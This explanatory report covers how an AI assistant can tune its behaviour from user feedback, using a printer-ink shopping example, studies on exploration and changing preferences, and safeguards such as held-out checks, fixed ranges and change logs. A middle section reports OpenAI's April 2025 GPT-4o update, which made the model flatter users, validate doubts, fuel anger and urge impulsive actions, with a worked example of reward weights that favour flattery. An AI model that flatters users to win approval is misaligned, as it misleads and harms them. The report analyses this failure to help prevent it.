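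| 10 | 0.68 | yes | silent | 0.8 |

Two unlucky offers push the threshold to 0.8, where it stays. That threshold makes no mistakes on the four recorded cases, so it looks perfect on the assistant's own data. Over all ten cases, it makes five mistakes, all missed chances to help, while a threshold of 0.6 would have made two.

Occasional exploration frees a threshold that is stuck too high. Suppose the assistant has a one-in-four chance of offering help even when the score is too low, and this happens at cases 5 and 10. The user welcomes the help at case 5, which lowers the threshold to 0.7. The assistant then offers help at case 8 too, and the user's welcome at case 10 returns the threshold to 0.6. Exploring at case 9 instead would have annoyed the user. For the shopping assistant, the safe way to explore is to ask about a purchase it would otherwise skip, since a question does far less harm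 than an unwanted cartridge.

Reweighting makes better use of these rare observations. An outcome with a one-in-four chance of being recorded stands for about four similar cases, so the assistant counts it four times. After case 10, the estimated number of mistakes is two for a threshold of 0.6, five for 0.7 and nine for 0.8. Without the weights, the estimates for 0.6 and 0.7 are both two. Reweighting cannot correct for cases that had no chance of being recorded.

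Weights matter less when the fitted model can represent the true probabilities, because a correct model is correct for both common and rare cases. Yuan trained a small model to sort bank customers' requests, using a record of which choices had been right, and found no benefit from weights. Keeping the failures in the training data mattered much more. A model trained only on successes answered 92% of requests with at least 95% confidence, but was right on 94% of those. A model trained on both successes and failures answered 74% at that confidence and was right on 99% of them. Yuan simulated the outcomes from known answers, and these figures come from one training run of each kind.

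How much to explore depends on how much harm a bad offer does. In *From Relevance to Execution Utility* (2026), more random exploration helped a gate predict which of an agent's tool calls were worth making, but the comparison did not account for the extra calls. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) warns that exploring only at the beginning concentrates mistakes in the early rounds, and instead spreads a limited amount of exploration over every round.

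An assistant can also look for missed opportunities to help afterwards. Coco, a desktop assistant that Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Deep Personalization*, searches its records for times when it stayed silent and the user then got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help, and it treats those silences as mistakes. In a week-long study with ten users, Coco's F1 for deciding when to step in rose from 0.20 to 0.52. That figure is for the whole system, which also learned from accepted and rejected offers. A user who got stuck needed help but might not have accepted it, and the PRISM gate of Fu and colleagues estimates need and acceptance separately. The method also requires continuous screenshots, so Coco preferably analyses them on the user's own machine.

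### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even plentiful, accurately recorded feedback can measure the wrong thing. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about a day.

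OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

For example, suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs-up has a weight of 0.3, the honest reply has the higher total, 1.06 to 0.87. At a weight of 1, the flattering reply has the higher total, 1.5 to 1.2, although the main reward hasn't changed.

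OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. People usually give a thumbs-up right after reading a reply, before they know whether the advice was any good. The GPT-5 router may have had a related problem if its comparisons left out waiting time. OpenAI describes its diagnosis of GPT‑4o as an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much of the change was due to thumbs-up data.

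Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, went further in a comment quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, calling any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI says the signal is still often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is a reason to give disapproval more weight than approval, although users can also give a thumbs-down to an unwelcome truth.

OpenAI's pre-launch test results were generally good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user data, a decision it later called wrong. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people reward flattery in the moment, flattery would have made the update look better on these measures, and adding more users to the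 trial would not have fixed the problem.

#### Would a small calibration have limited the harm?

Restricting what feedback can change prevents some of the harm from errors and bias. If thumbs-up data could change only the threshold at which an assistant buys printer ink without asking, the worst result would be too many cartridges or too many questions. The data could not teach the assistant to encourage someone's anger. A single number is also easy to inspect and quick to reset.

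But the fitted number could itself be a weight on agreeableness. Suppose 5% of a model's drafts are flattering, and software uses this weight to pick one of 16 drafts. If thumbs-up data push the weight high enough to outweigh everything else, users could get a flattering reply 56% of the time. Over-optimisation can therefore happen with only one parameter. Steering vectors carry a similar risk. For example, steering towards joy made models easier to mislead.

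Personal settings also make the problem harder to notice. OpenAI saw within days that the update was not working as intended, partly because a very large number of users gave feedback. If one person's assistant becomes a little more agreeable every week, only that person sees it, and they may well enjoy it. A small calibration would have made the harm narrower and easier to undo, but only a limit on the parameter's range would have kept the calibration from going too far.

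### Preferences that change

Correct feedback can become wrong when a user's preferences change. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) tested agents that keep written notes on each user. Language models performed most of the users' role, with 40 users for household tasks and 20 for online shopping. Partway through, the researchers changed the users' preferences. The table shows success rates in tests without feedback, after the agents had a chance to learn each set of preferences.

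| What the agent could use | Household, before | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Notes, questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Notes, corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Notes, both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, agents that could only ask questions did worse after users' preferences changed than agents with no memory. Once the question-asking agents had a confident note, such as a user's favourite drink, they stopped asking and kept acting on the old preference. Corrections solved this because they arrive whether or not the agent has doubts. Liang and colleagues prove that an agent that updates its notes after the first mistake following each change makes at most about one such mistake per change, provided that the user's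 correction reveals the right action.

The shopping results are less clear-cut. Agents that only asked questions scored 56.0% after the change, about twice the score of agents without memory, perhaps because products have several features and these agents still found something to ask about. Confident notes are a danger, but they don't always stop an agent from learning.

In *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the notes concern how much the agent should explain, ask or do on its own. Four simulated users each went through 99 sessions over four months, with five changes of preference. Agents with memory systems that search past conversations did no better than agents with no memory. Keeping notes in files helped, but agents then applied work preferences to personal matters and personal preferences to work. This resembles the failure of purchase limits to transfer between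 fashion and hotels.

For a fitted calibration, the usual remedy is to discount old labels. Suppose each label loses half its weight every 30 days and feedback arrives steadily. A month after a change, the labels from before it still have half the total weight, and after three months they have an eighth. Discounting also makes the fit less precise. With one label a day, the fit is never more precise than one based on about 87 equally weighted labels. With one a week, the limit is about 12, which is too few to fit five weights.

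Scheduled rechecks work better for someone who gives little feedback. The shopping assistant could ask before every twentieth purchase that it would otherwise make automatically. One surprising answer may be a slip, so the assistant can ask again on the next purchase and refit if the answer is the same. If the owner slips 10% of the time, two slips in a row would happen only 1% of the time.

### Checks on a fitted calibration

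A developer should test every fitted setting on labels not used in the fit. In Yuan's experiments with deliberately flipped feedback, stopping training at the point where the model best predicted held-out outcomes kept it from memorising the errors in all three runs. Small test sets still leave a lot of doubt. Even if the owner approves of all 40 held-out purchases, the true rate of unwanted ones could be as high as 7%.

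In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small model judges pairs of answers and passes a pair to GPT-6 when its confidence is below a threshold. When the threshold only had to keep the measured loss of accuracy within two points, the loss on other pairs exceeded two points in 40% to 50% of trials, however many labels were used to set it. Requiring a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points cut this to about 5% of trials with 96 labels.

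Held-out labels from the same source as the training labels can't show that a model is being tuned toward the wrong target. Some held-out labels should come from a different question, such as asking the owner a week after a purchase whether they are glad of it. OpenAI likewise said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Each parameter also needs a range that the developer sets before seeing any feedback. The ink-buying threshold might be allowed to move between 85% and 99%, by at most two percentage points a week. If a value reaches the end of its range, someone should check the labels, because either the range or the feedback is probably wrong.

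A record of changes should contain the old value, the new value, the date and the labels behind the change, so the owner can see why the assistant started buying more and restore an earlier setting. *Proactive Service Agents* similarly recommends that assistants record auditable reasons for their decisions. The parts of the GPT-4o update had looked harmless separately, which is a reason to test each new combination of settings.

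Some limits should stay fixed however often the user clicks "approve". People may click it without reading, as Anthropic suspects many users of Claude Code do, and a threshold that fell with every approval would soon let almost anything through. The shopping assistant could learn from approvals when to buy ink without asking, but a spending cap, or a rule to confirm anything non-returnable, should change only if the owner deliberately changes it in the settings.
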